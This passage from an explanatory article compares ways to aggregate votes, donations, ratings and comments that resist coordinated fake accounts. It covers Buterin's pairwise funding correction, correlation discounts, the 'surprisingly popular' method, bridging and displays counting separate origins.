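In 2019 Buterin suggested a correction. The top-up is a sum over pairs of donors, in this example $2 for each of the 4,950 pairs. The new rule multiplies each pair's share by *M*/(*M* + *v*), where the fund chooses *M*, and *v* measures how much the two donors' giving overlaps. Suppose *M* is 1 and all 100 accounts give $1 to each of the same 19 projects. Then *v* is 19, the multiplier is 1/20, and each project gets a top-up of $495 instead of $9,900. But if the accounts support only one project, *v* is 1 and the top-up is still $4,950. An operator can therefore keep more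 of the money by using different accounts for each project, though each new set of accounts takes money or effort to set up.

A review site could do something similar by estimating how strongly accounts' past ratings are correlated and replacing the total number of accounts with the effective number of sources. This would also give less weight to people who vote alike without sharing a source or an operator, such as neighbors who all support their local library or experts who agree because they are all right. The site can reduce the problem for experts by ignoring agreement that an item's quality explains, but it has to estimate that quality from the same ratings.

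### Asking people to predict the crowd

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published the "surprisingly popular" method, which is designed to find knowledge that only a minority has. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more common than they predicted.

Suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 65 say yes, and they predict on average that 90% of people will agree. The 35 who say no know that Philadelphia is a tempting mistake, and they predict that 75% will say yes. The average prediction is 85% yes and 15% no. Since 35% actually said no, "no" is more popular than predicted, or "surprisingly popular," and the method chooses it. In tests on subjects such as state capitals and skin lesions, the method made about 21% fewer errors than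 majority voting.

The "surprisingly popular" method needs a question with a correct answer, honest participants, and an informed minority that understands what everyone else is likely to believe. It is little help with matters of taste, such as whether a restaurant is pleasant. Collusion also damages it badly, because operators control their accounts' predictions as well as their answers. In the Philadelphia example, 20 accounts that answer "yes" but predict that nobody else will would make "yes" surprisingly popular, while reversing an ordinary 65–35 vote would take 31 accounts. The method can therefore be easier to manipulate than a simple count, even though it is better at finding hidden knowledge.

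### Comparing the rules

| Rule | What a manipulator needs | Effect on honest minorities | What readers have to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total or average | More accounts | They are outvoted but counted in full | Very little |
| Bridging | Accounts with histories in different camps, or in just one camp to block something | A large minority can block; a small one may have no camp of its own | People who usually disagree both approve |
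| Network trust | Friendships with genuine users | Newcomers and isolated groups count for less | Scores depend on links they can't see |
| Correlation discount | Accounts with unrelated histories | Close-knit groups count for less | People who usually vote together count for less |
| Surprisingly popular | Accounts that coordinate answers and predictions | An informed minority can win | The less common answer may win |

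Bridging is the easiest of the alternatives to explain, and it has by far the most evidence from a large public site. It suits questions where a site can show nothing when the camps disagree. A shop can't withhold a product's rating whenever buyers disagree, so a correlation discount probably works better there. The surprisingly popular method seems safest in a closed group whose members the organizer already knows.

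Proof of personhood would strengthen all of these rules but not replace them, since distinct people can still repeat one source.

### Showing where opinions come from

A site could also let readers do the weighing by showing the number of separate origins alongside the total. A comment page might show "1,000 comments from about 40 separate origins" and add that 600 of them repeat one press release. Readers would see that many people agreed but that there was little independent evidence.

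Some existing products do part of this. Ground News, a news app, shows which outlets cover a story, how they lean politically and who owns them. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports that X was testing highlights for posts that are popular among people who normally disagree. These highlights show readers that a post has varied support, but not the sources of that support.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether showing readers a count of separate origins improves their judgments. Readers in the experiments by Connor Desai and colleagues eventually discounted posts that named the same expert, but a small label with the count would be easier to overlook. A good test would show people both a fake crowd and a genuine one, because a label that made them doubt both equally would not help them.

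The display would also depend on how accurately the software counts origins. The software could group comments that share a link or a paragraph, but it might count one operator's personas as 40 separate origins if they cite different pages in different words. Readers would then trust the fake crowd more than if they had seen a plain total.
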